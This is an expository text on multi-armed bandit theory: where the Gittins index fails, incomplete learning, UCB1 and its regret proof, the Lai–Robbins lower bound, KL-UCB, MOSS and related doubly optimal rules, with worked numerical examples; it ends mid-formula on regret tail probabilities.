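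Bradt, Johnson and Karlin proved that this index gives the optimal policy when only one arm is unknown. With two unknown arms it can be suboptimal, even with only two pulls. Suppose each success gives a reward of 1, and arm 1 succeeds either every time or never, with equal probability. Arm 2 has a success rate of 1 with probability 2/7 and 1/2 with probability 5/7, so its mean is 0.643. The indices are 2/3 for arm 1 and 31/46, or 0.674, for arm 2, so the index rule starts with arm 2. The expected total reward is 1.286 when starting with arm 2 and 1.321 when starting with arm 1.

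The difference comes from the player's fallback. If arm 1 fails, the player can use the last pull on arm 2, which still has an expected payoff of 0.643. If arm 2 fails, the fallback is arm 1, which offers only its mean of 0.5 because no pulls would remain in which to use what it reveals. The index does not account for this difference because it is calculated by comparing each arm with the same known arm, whose payoff is constant.

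Adding a known arm that pays 0.65 makes arm 2 the best arm to start with, worth 1.339 compared with 1.325 for arm 1 and 1.300 for the known arm. Without the known arm, arm 1 is best, so the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Kleinberg connected to Gittins' theorem, also fails.

Lattimore gives a counterexample with two pulls and normally distributed rewards of variance 1. The prior for arm 1 has mean 0 and variance 1, and the prior for arm 2 has a variable mean ν and variance 1/2. The index of arm 1 is about 0.195 and that of arm 2 is about ν + 0.113, so the index rule starts with arm 2 once ν exceeds about 0.082. The optimal player starts with arm 2 only when ν exceeds about 0.116. At ν = 0.1, the expected total reward in this setup is 0.335 for starting with arm 1 and 0.318 for starting with arm 2. As before, this is because arm 1 provides more valuable information, which a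 player who leaves it for the last pull can't use.

The finite-horizon index rule is not Bayes-optimal, although Kaufmann and two co-authors stated in 2012, without proof, that it was. Lattimore corrected them. The rule loses little in practice. Kaufmann simulated a million games with two success/failure arms and uniform priors, for horizons of up to 70 pulls, and found that the rule's Bayesian regret was close to the minimum. Lattimore proved regret bounds for the rule and found its behaviour almost indistinguishable from optimal play with two arms and short horizons.

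### Why geometric discounting is special

Berry and Fristedt showed in 1985 that the theorem does not hold in general if the discounting isn't geometric (recounted in Banks and Sundaram, *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, 1994). Weber's proof relies on geometric discounting because a pause then scales down all of an arm's later rewards by the same factor, which leaves the best plan for that arm unchanged.

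A fixed horizon gives each of the first n rewards a weight of 1 and every later one a weight of 0. Delaying a plan by k steps therefore leaves its early rewards at full weight and cuts off the last k. The loss is much greater for an arm whose value lies in what the player might learn from it than for an arm that gives the same reward every time. The value of an arm therefore depends on how long the player will spend on other arms first, which in turn depends on those arms.

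Geometric discounting avoids this because the relative weights of future rewards are the same at every step. In the equivalent game with a random end, a player who has made 100 pulls can expect as many more as a player who has just started. Farias and Gutin (2022), in *Optimistic Gittins Indices*, note that even minor changes to this random horizon seem to make the problem intractable. Geometric discounting doesn't help if there is also a fixed last pull. In the two-pull example with success/failure arms, when the second reward is discounted by γ = 0.95, arm 2 still has the higher index, but it is still better to start with arm 1.

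### Giving up on the better arm

Even when all the conditions hold and the index rule is optimal, it may never find the best arm, which economists call incomplete learning. In an earlier example, an optimal player with γ = 0.95 abandons a good arm after a run of failures and never returns to it. Farias and Gutin prove that incomplete learning can occur at any fixed γ below 1, using an example in which the player never tries the better arm.

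In their construction, arm 1 is known to pay 1/2 on average. Arm 2 is a success/failure arm with a Beta(α, α+1) prior, where α is small, so the player is nearly certain that its success rate is close to 0. Its true success rate θ happens to be above 1/2. To show that the player won't try arm 2, they give it an unrealistic advantage: they suppose that a single pull reveals θ exactly. Trying arm 2 once and then using the better arm forever is then worth

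α/(1+2α) + γ·E[max(θ, 1/2)]/(1−γ),

where the expectation is over the prior. As α shrinks towards 0, this falls towards (γ/2)/(1−γ). Playing arm 1 forever is worth (1/2)/(1−γ), which is more. So for any γ there is some α small enough that the player starts with arm 1. Pulling arm 1 reveals nothing new, so the player faces the same decision at every later step and makes the same choice.

For γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 is small enough, giving arm 2 a prior mean of about 0.045 and a chance of about 3% of being better than arm 1. Trying arm 2 lowers the expected reward on the first pull by 0.455. Even if that pull revealed θ exactly, the expected later gain would be at most 0.9/0.1 × 0.5 × 0.032, or about 0.14. If θ is 0.8, the player loses 0.3 on every pull by staying with arm 1, so the regret is 300 after 1,000 pulls and 3,000 after 10,000.

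Incomplete learning doesn't depend on the extreme prior in this construction. According to *Bandit problems with infinitely many arms*, Banks and Sundaram proved in 1992 that, under geometric discounting, whenever an optimal strategy selects an arm, it has a positive probability of selecting that arm forever after. A good arm that isn't in use may therefore never be selected again.

Economists met the problem in pricing theory. In 1974, Rothschild considered a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices without knowing how demand depends on price. He found that a seller who follows an optimal policy is generally not certain to ever learn the true demand. Two sellers facing the same demand can therefore settle on different prices because their first few customers behaved differently. Later work extended the result to much more general choices of price. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete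 Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, showed that discounting leads to incomplete learning in a general bandit model where the Gittins index gives the optimal strategy.

Gittins' theorem still holds here, because it concerns the expected discounted reward averaged over the prior, whereas regret proportional to n measures undiscounted losses at one particular value of θ. In the example with θ = 0.8, the total discounted loss never exceeds 0.3/(1−0.9) = 3, and everything after the hundredth pull contributes less than 0.0003. The player knew from the start that arm 2 might be better, but trying it would have lowered the expected discounted reward. A player who cares about the ten-thousandth pull as much as the first has chosen the wrong objective by setting γ = 0.9. One remedy is to raise γ as play continues.

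Conversely, a rule that performs well in the long run may not be the best choice when rewards are discounted. In *Choosing a Good Toolkit II*, Francetich and Kreps (2023) simulated six rules of thumb, including UCB and Thompson sampling, with discounted rewards. Thompson sampling chooses each arm with probability equal to the current probability that it is the best. UCB and Thompson sampling usually perform best in the long run, but in these simulations they sometimes did worse than rules that weigh what exploring gives up against what it gains.

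In a clinical trial, a regulator may need information that a bandit rule doesn't collect. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) compares bandit rules, including ones based on the Gittins index, with fixed randomisation. The bandit rules give more patients the better treatment, but the trials have low statistical power, so they are less likely to detect a real difference between treatments. That trade-off may be good for the patients in the trial, but a regulator deciding about everyone else needs to know how the treatments compare.

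### Several pulls at once and restless arms

The index rule can fail even without uncertainty if the player pulls two arms at each step. Let arms A and B each pay 1 on their first pull and nothing afterwards, and let arm C pay 0.9 on each of its first two pulls and nothing afterwards. With γ = 0.9, the indices are 1, 1 and 0.9. The index rule pulls A and B first, then needs two more steps to collect from C, for a total of 3.54. Pulling A and C, then B and C, gives 3.61. The index rule does worse because it starts C late and so wastes one pull at each of the last two steps. The rule still does well as a heuristic. In simulations by Farias and Gutin with several pulls per step, choosing the arms with the highest approximate indices gave an average regret of about 11, compared with 15.2 for Thompson sampling.

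An arm is restless if its state can change while the player is pulling another. Suppose one arm offers a single payment of 1 at any time, another offers a single payment of 0.9 that lapses unless the player takes it now, and the discount factor is 0.9. The Gittins index rule takes the larger payment first and earns 1 in total, while taking the smaller one first earns 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. In 1988 Whittle proposed an index for restless arms: the payment per step for resting an arm that makes the player indifferent between pulling it and resting it. For an arm that freezes when unpulled, this is the Gittins index. The two arms here have Whittle indices of 1 and 0.9, so Whittle's rule also takes the larger payment first. For some arms the index isn't well defined, because raising the payment for resting can make the player switch from resting to pulling in some state. Index policies still do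 well on particular classes of problem. Liu (2021) studied restless arms whose states the player observes with errors, proved an index policy optimal for homogeneous systems, and found it near-optimal in numerical experiments more generally. A fixed horizon also makes every arm restless, because the number of pulls left is part of the arm's state and falls whether or not the player pulls that arm.

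### Switching costs

Changing jobs or suppliers usually costs something, so economists would like an index that accounts for switching costs. Such an index must at least depend on whether the arm is already in use, because staying with an arm costs less than switching to an identical one. Banks and Sundaram prove that no index of this kind is optimal for every problem, even when every switch costs the same.

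In one numerical example, each arm pays 1 every time or never, γ = 0.5, and each switch costs 0.5. The arm in use is good with probability 3/17, and the other arm with probability 27/50. Any optimal index would have to match the values found by comparing each arm with arms whose payoffs are known, which are 0.300 for the arm in use and 0.302 for the other. An index rule would therefore switch at once, which is worth 0.580, but pulling the current arm once more and switching only if it pays nothing is worth 0.592.

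The comparison misleads because the value of switching to the new arm depends on whether the player might come back, so no single number can describe the new arm in both cases. A player who leaves a known arm that pays 0.302 will return to it if the new arm turns out to be worthless, which makes leaving more attractive. A player who leaves the arm with a 3/17 chance of being good won't return, because that arm would be worth only 0.353 and switching back costs 0.5.

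An index policy is still optimal in a closely related problem, Weitzman's "Pandora's box", where the player pays only the first time they use an arm and can return to it for free. For ordinary switching costs, Glazebrook and Minty (2009), in *A Generalized Gittins Index*, call the search for optimal policies "famously intractable". *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits* builds on a result by Asawa and Teneketzis, who gave each state a continuation index and a switching index. The continuation index is the ordinary Gittins index and applies to an arm in use, while the switching index applies to an arm the player would have to move to. The two indices determine only some features of the optimal policy.

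### Correlated arms

If the arms are correlated, pulling one can be valuable for what it reveals about the others, but an index based only on each arm's own data omits that value. Suppose exactly one of ten arms pays 1 every time and the other nine never pay. An eleventh arm pays between 0.01 and 0.10, and the amount identifies the good arm. At γ = 0.9, each of the ten arms has an index of 0.526, while the eleventh arm's is at most 0.10. The index rule therefore tries the ten arms one by one until it finds the good one, and earns 6.5 on average. Pulling the eleventh arm first and then the good arm forever earns about 9.1.

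No general rule replaces the index here, and simple rules work only for special priors. For example, greedy play is optimal in Bradt, Johnson and Karlin's problem, where only two pairs of success rates are possible. Kim, Cha and Lee (2002), in *A Note on the Two Dependent Bernoulli Arms*, found that greedy play isn't optimal in general when the prior covers more than two pairs.

Correlation can also make learning easier. Suppose each arm's mean is a known, non-constant linear function of one unknown number. Every pull then gives information about every arm, so the player eventually learns the unknown number whichever arms they pull. Even a greedy player avoids incomplete learning and settles on the best arm with probability 1.

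## Upper confidence bounds

A player who wants low regret at fixed means, with no prior and no discounting, could test the arms first and choose one afterwards. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, calculates how long the test should be for two arms. If the player knows both the gap Δ and the horizon n, the test should last about 4·ln(nΔ²)/Δ² pulls, half on each arm, and the player should then stay with the arm that did better. For success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 and 10,000 pulls, the test takes 1,842 pulls and reduces expected reward by about 92. The player then chooses the wrong arm with probability at most 2%, which adds at most 20 to the regret, for a total of at most 112.

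The player doesn't know the gap in advance, because it depends on the means the player is trying to learn. With more than two arms, the test must also be long enough to distinguish the best arm from the second best, even if most of the others are obviously bad after a few pulls.

An arm's upper confidence bound is the highest mean reward that is still plausible given the arm's data. Pulling the arm with the highest bound avoids both problems. If that arm is good, the player earns a lot, and if it isn't, the new rewards bring its bound down. Lai and Robbins introduced such bounds in 1985, but theirs were hard to compute because they depended on the whole sequence of an arm's rewards. In 1995, Agrawal found simpler bounds that need only the total. In *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002), Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer modified Agrawal's rule into UCB1 and proved a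 regret bound that holds after any number of pulls, not just in the limit.

### The UCB1 score

UCB1 requires only that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Its bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from the true mean. For s rewards from an arm with mean μ, and any a > 0,

P(average ≤ μ − a) ≤ e^(−2sa²),

and the same limit applies to averages that are too high by a or more.

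Suppose the player has made t pulls in all and wants the true mean to exceed the score with probability at most 1/t⁴. Setting e^(−2sa²) = t^(−4) gives a = √(2 ln t / s). The score of arm i is therefore

average reward of arm i + √(2 ln t / Nᵢ),

where Nᵢ is the number of times the player has pulled arm i. After 1,000 pulls in all, the bonus is 1.18 for an arm with 10 pulls, 0.37 for one with 100 and 0.12 for one with 890. A bonus above 1 guarantees that the arm's score is higher than any possible mean, so the data have not yet ruled anything out.

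The permitted failure probability shrinks with t because with a fixed one, such as 5%, the player could permanently abandon a good arm, as can happen under the greedy rule. An arm whose upper bound happened to fall below the other arms' means could stay there forever. With ln t in the bonus, the score of an ignored arm keeps rising, slowly but without limit.

### A few rounds by hand

In the earlier example, two success/failure arms had means 0.9 and 0.1, and the greedy rule failed when the first pull of the good arm gave a failure and the first pull of the bad arm gave a success. UCB1 recovers from the same start. The table shows one likely continuation, with each arm's record given as successes out of pulls.

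| Pulls so far | Good arm: record, score | Bad arm: record, score | Next pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 of 1, 1.18 | 1 of 1, 2.18 | bad arm, fails |
| 3 | 0 of 1, 1.48 | 1 of 2, 1.55 | bad arm, fails |
| 4 | 0 of 1, 1.67 | 1 of 3, 1.29 | good arm, succeeds |
| 5 | 1 of 2, 1.77 | 1 of 3, 1.37 | good arm, succeeds |
| 6 | 2 of 3, 1.76 | 1 of 3, 1.43 | good arm, succeeds |

After four pulls, the good arm's average is still 0 and the bad arm's is 1/3, so a greedy player would stay with the bad arm. UCB1 goes back to the good arm because one failure is weak evidence and the good arm's bonus has grown from 1.18 to 1.67. Even if the bad arm had succeeded every time, the good arm would have been pulled a second time by the seventh pull.

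The rule also returns to worse arms. If the good arm keeps succeeding, then after 13 pulls in total it has succeeded 9 times out of 10 and its score has fallen to 1.62. The bad arm hasn't been pulled in the meantime, and its score has risen to 1.64, so it gets pull 14. The rule never stops returning to the bad arm, but it does so less often over time, because each pull shrinks that arm's bonus and ln t takes longer to make up the difference.

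### Why UCB1 rarely pulls a bad arm

Auer and colleagues proved that, after any number n of pulls, the regret of UCB1 is at most

8·Σ (ln n)/Δᵢ + (1 + π²/3)·Σ Δᵢ,

where both sums run over the arms that are worse than the best. Since regret is the sum of Δᵢ·E[Nᵢ(n)], it is enough to show that the player pulls each bad arm at most 8 ln n/Δᵢ² + 1 + π²/3 times on average.

Consider a moment when the player pulls a bad arm i. Its score is then at least as high as the best arm's. That can only happen if at least one of these statements is true:

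1. The best arm's average is too low by at least its own bonus.
2. Arm i's average is too high by at least its own bonus.
3. Arm i's bonus is more than half the gap Δᵢ.

If all three are false, the best arm's score is above μ*. Arm i's score is below μᵢ plus twice its bonus, which is at most μᵢ + Δᵢ = μ*. The best arm therefore has the higher score, and the player would have pulled it instead. For example, suppose the means are 0.6 and 0.5, and the worse arm's bonus has fallen to 0.04. If each arm's average is within its bonus of its true mean, the worse arm's score is below 0.58 and the best arm's is above 0.6.

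The third statement holds only when the player hasn't yet sampled the arm enough, meaning that 2·√(2 ln t / Nᵢ) > Δᵢ, or equivalently Nᵢ < 8 ln t/Δᵢ². Since t never exceeds n, this case accounts for at most 8 ln n/Δᵢ² pulls, rounded up to a whole number.

The first two statements describe failed confidence bounds. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a fixed number of rewards, but the number of pulls an arm has had depends on how well it did. An arm with a run of bad luck gets fewer pulls, so its average is more likely to stay low than the average of a sample whose size was fixed in advance. Auer and colleagues therefore consider every number of pulls that the two arms could have had. At time t there are at most t² pairs of these numbers, and for each pair the chance that either bound fails is at most 2/t⁴, so the total for time t is at most 2/t². Summing this over all t gives π²/3, which means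 failed bounds cause at most about 3.3 pulls of arm i on average, however long the player continues.

Auer and colleagues point out that the proof still holds if rewards on different arms depend on one another, or if the distribution of an arm's rewards changes from pull to pull, provided their expected value given the arm's past rewards is always μᵢ. The Gittins theorem requires much stricter assumptions because it guarantees the exact optimum, rather than only an upper limit on the loss as for UCB1.

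The constant is also easy to improve. Seldin attributes part of the 8 to "one unnecessary union bound", meaning that the 2002 proof adds up failure probabilities over pairs of pull counts when it could treat each arm separately. That would leave only t cases per arm, so a failure probability of 1/t³ is enough, the bonus shrinks to √(3 ln t/(2Nᵢ)) and the 8 becomes a 6. A bonus of √(ln t / Nᵢ) reduces it to 4, but the expected number of failed bounds then grows like ln n instead of staying constant.

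The same argument works for many estimates besides a plain average. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis*, reduces it to the single condition that, with high probability, every estimate stays within its bonus of the true mean at every sample size up to n. When this holds and a bad arm's bonus has become small compared with its gap, the player can't pull that arm again. His applications include rules that estimate each arm's variance, linear models with finitely many arms, and heavy-tailed rewards with a robust estimate of the mean. As written, the proof assumes that the best arm's average differs from its mean by at most a quarter of the gap, which may be false if the player has rarely pulled that arm. The usual argument from UCB1 fixes this, since the best arm's score is above μ* however few pulls it has had. Because the result is so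 general, its constants are also large. For means of 0.6 and 0.5 and a horizon of 10,000 pulls, his upper bound on pulls of the worse arm is about 31,700, which is more than the whole horizon. *A UCB Bandit Algorithm for General ML-Based Estimators* (2026) uses the three-case argument almost unchanged for estimates from machine-learning models.

### The least that any good rule can lose

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that logarithmic growth is the best possible, and they also found the best possible constant in front of the logarithm. Their theorem covers rules whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of n, whatever the arms' means. This condition is needed to exclude rules like "always pull arm 1", which has no regret if arm 1 is the best.

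The constant depends on how hard it is to tell two success rates apart. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

kl(p, q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1−p)·ln((1−p)/(1−q)).

The quantity kl(p, q) is the average amount by which one reward from an arm with success rate p shifts the log odds towards p and away from q. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, a failure shifts them by +0.223 and a success by −0.182, so the average is only 0.0204. The theorem states that, for every bad arm i, the ratio of E[Nᵢ(n)] to ln n eventually stays above any number smaller than 1/kl(μᵢ, μ*). When n is large, the player must therefore pull the arm at least about ln n/kl(μᵢ, μ*) times on average.

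Kaufmann and Garivier give a short proof by comparing two problems. In the real one, the arms have success rates 0.6 and 0.5. The alternative differs only in the second arm's rate, which is slightly above 0.6, say 0.61. A good rule must give the second arm nearly all the pulls in the alternative problem, or it would lose too much. The probability that the second arm gets fewer than half the pulls there must therefore be tiny, close to 1/n, while the same event is almost certain in the real problem.

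So the rule has to behave very differently in the two problems, although they differ only in the second arm's rewards. By a general inequality, the expected number of pulls of the second arm, times kl(0.5, 0.61), must be at least the divergence between the event's probabilities in the two problems. For one probability near 1 and another near 1/n, that divergence is about ln n. Moving the alternative rate from 0.61 down towards 0.6 gives the theorem.

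For 10,000 pulls, ln n is 9.21 and the required number of pulls is 9.21/0.0204, or 451. After that many pulls of an arm with success rate 0.5, the data are typically about 10,000 times as likely under a rate of 0.5 as under a rate of 0.6. A player can't rely on much weaker evidence, because being wrong would mean using the worse arm for nearly all of the 10,000 pulls.

Regret grows logarithmically with n because the player can only get this evidence by pulling an arm that is probably worse. Seldin sets an exercise in which the player may pull one arm at each step but observe the reward of another, and the regret then stops growing with n. *On the Benefits of Free Exploration for Regret Minimization in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives the player some pulls before losses start to count. With enough of these pulls, the later regret is strictly below the Lai–Robbins level.

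### What the guarantee is worth

For success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 and 10,000 pulls, the UCB1 bound on expected regret is 8 × 9.21/0.1 + 0.4, or about 737. The leading Lai–Robbins term is 451 × 0.1, or about 45. Always pulling the worse arm gives the maximum expected regret, 1,000, and choosing an arm by coin toss before each pull gives 500.

So the guarantee doesn't even establish that UCB1 beats tossing a coin here. The bound drops below the total at stake after about 7,100 pulls, and below the coin-tosser's loss after about 15,400. Over a million pulls it is about 1,106, just over 1% of the 100,000 at stake, because each doubling of the horizon adds only 55.

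The rule loses far less than its guarantee allows. If both averages always equalled the true means, the two scores would be level after 10,000 pulls with about 880 of them on the worse arm, for a loss of about 88. Luck changes the exact number. Most of the 737 arises because the proof allows for a worse arm whose average is too high by a full bonus on every pull, and ignores the best arm's own bonus. The bound guarantees that the average loss over many runs grows no faster than ln n, for any rewards between 0 and 1 and without any tuning. It doesn't predict the actual loss, and a rule with a smaller bound may still do worse in practice. A single run can also go much worse than the average.

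The Lai–Robbins theorem describes horizons so long that any reasonable rule has found the best arm with high probability, so the figure of 45 is not a strict minimum. Kaufmann and Garivier describe a "wrong folk theorem" among practitioners that no strategy can ever have regret below the Lai–Robbins term. In this example, that term is already 22.6 after 100 pulls, when the most anyone could have lost is 10. Every strategy's regret initially grows in proportion to n, and if the problem is hard enough, this phase may be all a player ever sees.

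### KL-UCB

UCB1's guarantee in the example is 16 times the Lai–Robbins term, and nearly all of the difference comes from a bonus that is larger than necessary. Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, proved that a bonus of roughly √(ln t/(2Nᵢ)), half the size of UCB1's, reduces the leading term from 8 ln n/Δ to ln n/(2Δ). In the example, the reduced term is 46, almost the same as the Lai–Robbins term of 45.

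Garivier and Cappé can use the smaller bonus because they bound the total failure probability more tightly. The 2002 proof adds up a failure probability for every possible number of pulls, which overcounts because an arm's average after 1,000 pulls is nearly the same as after 1,001. Garivier and Cappé divide the possible numbers into blocks of geometrically increasing size and bound the failure probability once per block. This replaces a factor of t in the total failure probability with a factor of about (ln t)², so the confidence bounds need to be only slightly wider than those for a single fixed sample size.

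The remaining difference is between 2Δ² and kl(μᵢ, μ*). The divergence is never smaller than 2Δ², and near 0.5 they are almost equal (0.0204 against 0.02). For success rates of 0.1 and 0.05, kl(0.05, 0.1) is 0.0167 and 2Δ² is 0.005, so a bonus based on Hoeffding's inequality leads to more than three times as many pulls of the worse arm as necessary. This happens because Hoeffding's inequality must hold for every distribution between 0 and 1, including the most variable ones, while an arm that rarely succeeds varies much less.

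KL-UCB takes this into account by using the divergence itself. An arm's score is the largest q for which

Nᵢ·kl(average of arm i, q) ≤ ln t + c·ln ln t.

The left-hand side measures how strongly the arm's record counts against a success rate of q, and the score is the highest q that the record doesn't yet make too implausible. For example, after 10,000 pulls across all arms, an arm with 5 successes in 100 pulls has a score of about 0.20 with c = 0, compared with 0.48 under UCB1.

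It's easy to see why the rule matches the lower bound. Once the player has a good estimate of a bad arm's mean, the arm's score falls below μ* as soon as Nᵢ·kl(μᵢ, μ*) exceeds about ln t. The player therefore pulls it about ln n/kl(μᵢ, μ*) times, which is exactly what Lai and Robbins require. Garivier and Cappé prove this for success/failure arms. Their finite-time bound on the number of pulls has the form

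(1+ε)·ln n/kl(μᵢ, μ*) + C₁·ln ln n + C₂(ε)/n^β(ε)

for any ε > 0, and the extra terms are not negligible at ordinary horizons. With all the terms of their proof filled in and the best choice of ε, the guarantee for rates of 0.6 and 0.5 over 10,000 pulls is about 155. That is far below UCB1's 737 but still more than three times the leading term.

The proof uses c = 3, but they recommend c = 0 in practice. A natural alternative is to replace the right-hand side with 1.1·ln t, which gives similar results because it eventually exceeds ln t + 3 ln ln t, though only after more than 2 × 10⁵¹ pulls.

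KL-UCB also works for other rewards between 0 and 1, because success/failure rewards are the hardest case, being the least concentrated for a given mean. *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) treats UCB as the same rule with 2(p−q)² in place of kl(p, q), and shows that KL-UCB always has the smaller finite-time bound. But KL-UCB may not match the lower bound when rewards can take values other than 0 and 1. In one simulation by Garivier and Cappé, the rewards had exponential distributions cut off at 10, which vary far less than rewards of 0 or 10 with the same mean. KL-UCB was clearly suboptimal, and a version using the divergence for exponential distributions did much better.

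Their other simulations used success/failure arms, with 50,000 runs of up to 20,000 pulls. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.8, KL-UCB pulled the worse arm significantly fewer times than the Lai–Robbins term, which confirms that the term isn't a lower bound in a finite run. In a harder problem, the best of ten arms had a rate of 0.1 and the others had rates between 0.01 and 0.05, as is common in online advertising. The leading term at 20,000 pulls is about 173 for KL-UCB and 648 for UCB with the smaller bonus, and KL-UCB did perform much better. Across all the experiments, it was the only one of the five alternatives that always beat basic UCB.

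Auer and colleagues had earlier tried adapting the bonus to each arm's estimated variance. Their UCB1-Tuned did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all their experiments, but they couldn't prove a regret bound for it. Other rules that reach the Lai–Robbins constant include Bayes-UCB, which scores each arm by a high quantile of its posterior distribution.

### The worst case over all gaps

Every bound so far depends on the gaps, which the user doesn't know. The bounds also grow without limit as a gap shrinks, even though confusing two nearly equal arms loses little reward. With two arms, the regret can't exceed nΔ, which is the tighter bound when the gap is small. For 10,000 pulls, nΔ and the UCB1 bound meet at a gap of about 0.086, where both are about 860. The user therefore knows before the first pull that UCB1's regret with two arms won't exceed about 860 out of a possible 10,000,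 whatever the means.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a gap-dependent bound and a worst-case bound on the regret of UCB. The gap-dependent bound is often tighter for a particular problem, while the worst-case bound holds for all problems at once. For UCB1 with K arms and n rounds, the worst-case bound is of order √(Kn ln n).

The best achievable order for the worst-case loss is √(Kn). With n pulls and K arms, the average arm gets n/K pulls, and detecting a gap of Δ takes roughly 1/Δ² pulls. If the gap is √(K/n), detecting it takes roughly n/K pulls, so the player has barely enough pulls to find the best arm and loses some fixed share of nΔ = √(Kn). Kaufmann and Garivier quote a lower bound of √(Kn)/20 for success/failure arms, which means that every rule loses at least that much on some set of means. With two arms and 10,000 pulls, √(Kn) is 141 and the lower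 bound is 7.

The gap that makes a problem hardest shrinks as the horizon grows, whereas Lai and Robbins fix the gap and then let n increase. A rule can therefore have regret of order ln n on each fixed problem and regret of order √(Kn) in the worst case, and good performance by one standard doesn't imply good performance by the other.

The same rate appears in a related problem that also penalises the player for departing from a reference policy. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) shows that the worst-case regret is of order √(Kn), up to logarithmic factors, when the penalty is weak, and grows only logarithmically in n when it is strong. The rule it analyses is also called KL-UCB, but it is for this penalised objective.

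Audibert and Bubeck removed the extra factor of √(ln n) in 2009 with a rule called MOSS. Its score, as given by Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, is

average reward of arm i + √( max{0, ln(n/(K·Nᵢ))} / Nᵢ ).

The logarithm now compares the arm's number of pulls with n/K, an equal share of the total. The bonus is still large for an arm with few pulls, but it falls to zero once the arm has had n/K pulls. The table shows the three bonuses after 10,000 pulls for an arm with an average of 0.5, with two arms and a horizon of 10,000.

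| Pulls of the arm | UCB1 | KL-UCB (c = 0) | MOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.357 | 0.459 | 0.788 |
| 100 | 0.429 | 0.205 | 0.198 |
| 1,000 | 0.136 | 0.068 | 0.040 |
| 5,000 | 0.061 | 0.030 | 0 |

Ménard and Garivier (2017), in *A minimax and asymptotically optimal algorithm for stochastic bandits*, explain why the bonus has to disappear. When the gap is √(K/n), a player who pulls a bad arm many more than n/K times cannot keep the regret to order √(Kn). When the best arm is far ahead, bad arms never get close to n/K pulls, so removing the bonus after n/K pulls does little harm.

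MOSS requires the horizon n in advance, though a variant replaces n with the total number of pulls so far. It doesn't achieve the Lai–Robbins constant, and in some problems it does worse than ordinary UCB. Its bonus shrinks as K grows, so it is less likely to retry a promising arm when there are many others. Removing K from the logarithm reduces this problem.

### Rules that are optimal in both senses

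Ménard and Garivier combined the two ideas in a rule called kl-UCB++, the first that anyone proved optimal by both standards. An arm's score is again the largest q for which the evidence Nᵢ·kl(average, q) stays under a limit, but the limit is now

ln₊( x·(ln₊²(x) + 1) ), with x = n/(K·Nᵢ),

where ln₊ is the logarithm, or 0 if the logarithm is negative. For an arm with few pulls, this is close to ln n, which gives the Lai–Robbins constant. For an arm with n/K pulls or more it is 0, as in MOSS. The result covers success/failure rewards, normal rewards with known variance and other families with one parameter. For general rewards between 0 and 1, the same regret bounds hold but the rule no longer has the best constant.

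*KL-UCB-switch* (2018) extends the double optimality to all rewards between 0 and 1. Its rule uses a KL score while an arm has at most (n/K)^(1/5) pulls and the MOSS score after that. Lattimore's ADA-UCB, also from 2018, achieves the same for normally distributed rewards. It compares an arm's number of pulls with those of the other arms, so the bonus adapts to how many serious competitors are left.

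In these results, "optimal" in the worst-case sense allows any constant factor. The explicit bound for kl-UCB++ is 76·√(Kn/4) for rewards between 0 and 1, plus at most K. With two arms and 10,000 pulls, that comes to about 5,374, more than five times the most the player could lose with rates of 0.6 and 0.5. For that pair of arms, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 289,000 pulls.

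Lai–Robbins optimality may take effect only at extremely long horizons. With two arms and 10,000 pulls, KL-UCB-switch uses its KL score for only the first five pulls of each arm. The horizon would have to be about 5 × 10¹⁶ for that score to cover the 49·ln n pulls that the worse arm needs when the success rates are 0.6 and 0.5. These theorems show that the two standards are compatible, but simulations are more useful for choosing a rule for 10,000 pulls.

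Recent work has also found that some rules with optimal worst-case regret can make standard confidence intervals unreliable, a problem that regret doesn't measure. Experimenters often need these intervals after a clinical trial or a website test, to estimate how good each option was. The intervals rely on each arm's average reward being approximately normally distributed, which is true if the rule is stable, meaning that the number of pulls of each arm settles close to some predictable value as n grows. UCB1 is stable. Praharaj and Khamaru proved that MOSS, ADA-UCB, kl-UCB++, KL-UCB-switch and five related rules are not, and in their simulations the averages were visibly non-normal. Whether any rule can be both stable and optimal in the worst case is an open question. According to *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026), rules with the best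 Lai–Robbins constant can have heavy-tailed regret, meaning that very large losses are rare but not negligible.

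## How the regret of UCB varies from run to run

A regret bound limits the average loss over many runs, but a hospital runs a clinical trial only once. The loss in a single run is Σ ΔᵢNᵢ(n), where Nᵢ(n) is now the actual number of pulls of arm i instead of its average. This sum measures only the loss from pulling worse arms and excludes random variation in individual rewards.

A bound on the average loss only weakly limits the probability of a bad run. By Markov's inequality, the loss reaches k times its average with probability at most 1/k. If the average is C·ln n, a loss of cn therefore has probability at most (C/c)·(ln n)/n. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2023) proved that for many rules with the best possible average, the true probability falls hardly any faster than this bound as n grows.

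Most runs stay close to the average. For normally distributed rewards with variance 1 and a long horizon, the loss under UCB is approximately normal, with mean (2/Δ)·ln n and variance (8/Δ²)·ln n. For a gap Δ of 0.5 and n = 10,000 pulls, the mean is 37 and the standard deviation is 17. If the normal approximation also held for extreme losses, a loss of 2,500 would have a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰.

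The true probability is at least about 2 in a million, which is the chance that the best arm's first reward is at least 4.6 below its mean. KL-UCB's bonus for these rewards is √(2 ln t/Nᵢ), so an arm pulled once has a bonus of only 4.1 after 5,000 total pulls. After such a low first reward, the player won't try the best arm again in that time, and loses about 2,500.

Fan and Glynn's theorem covers rules that achieve the Lai–Robbins constant. For most continuous reward distributions, including normal ones with known variance,

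P(loss > x) ≈ 1/x

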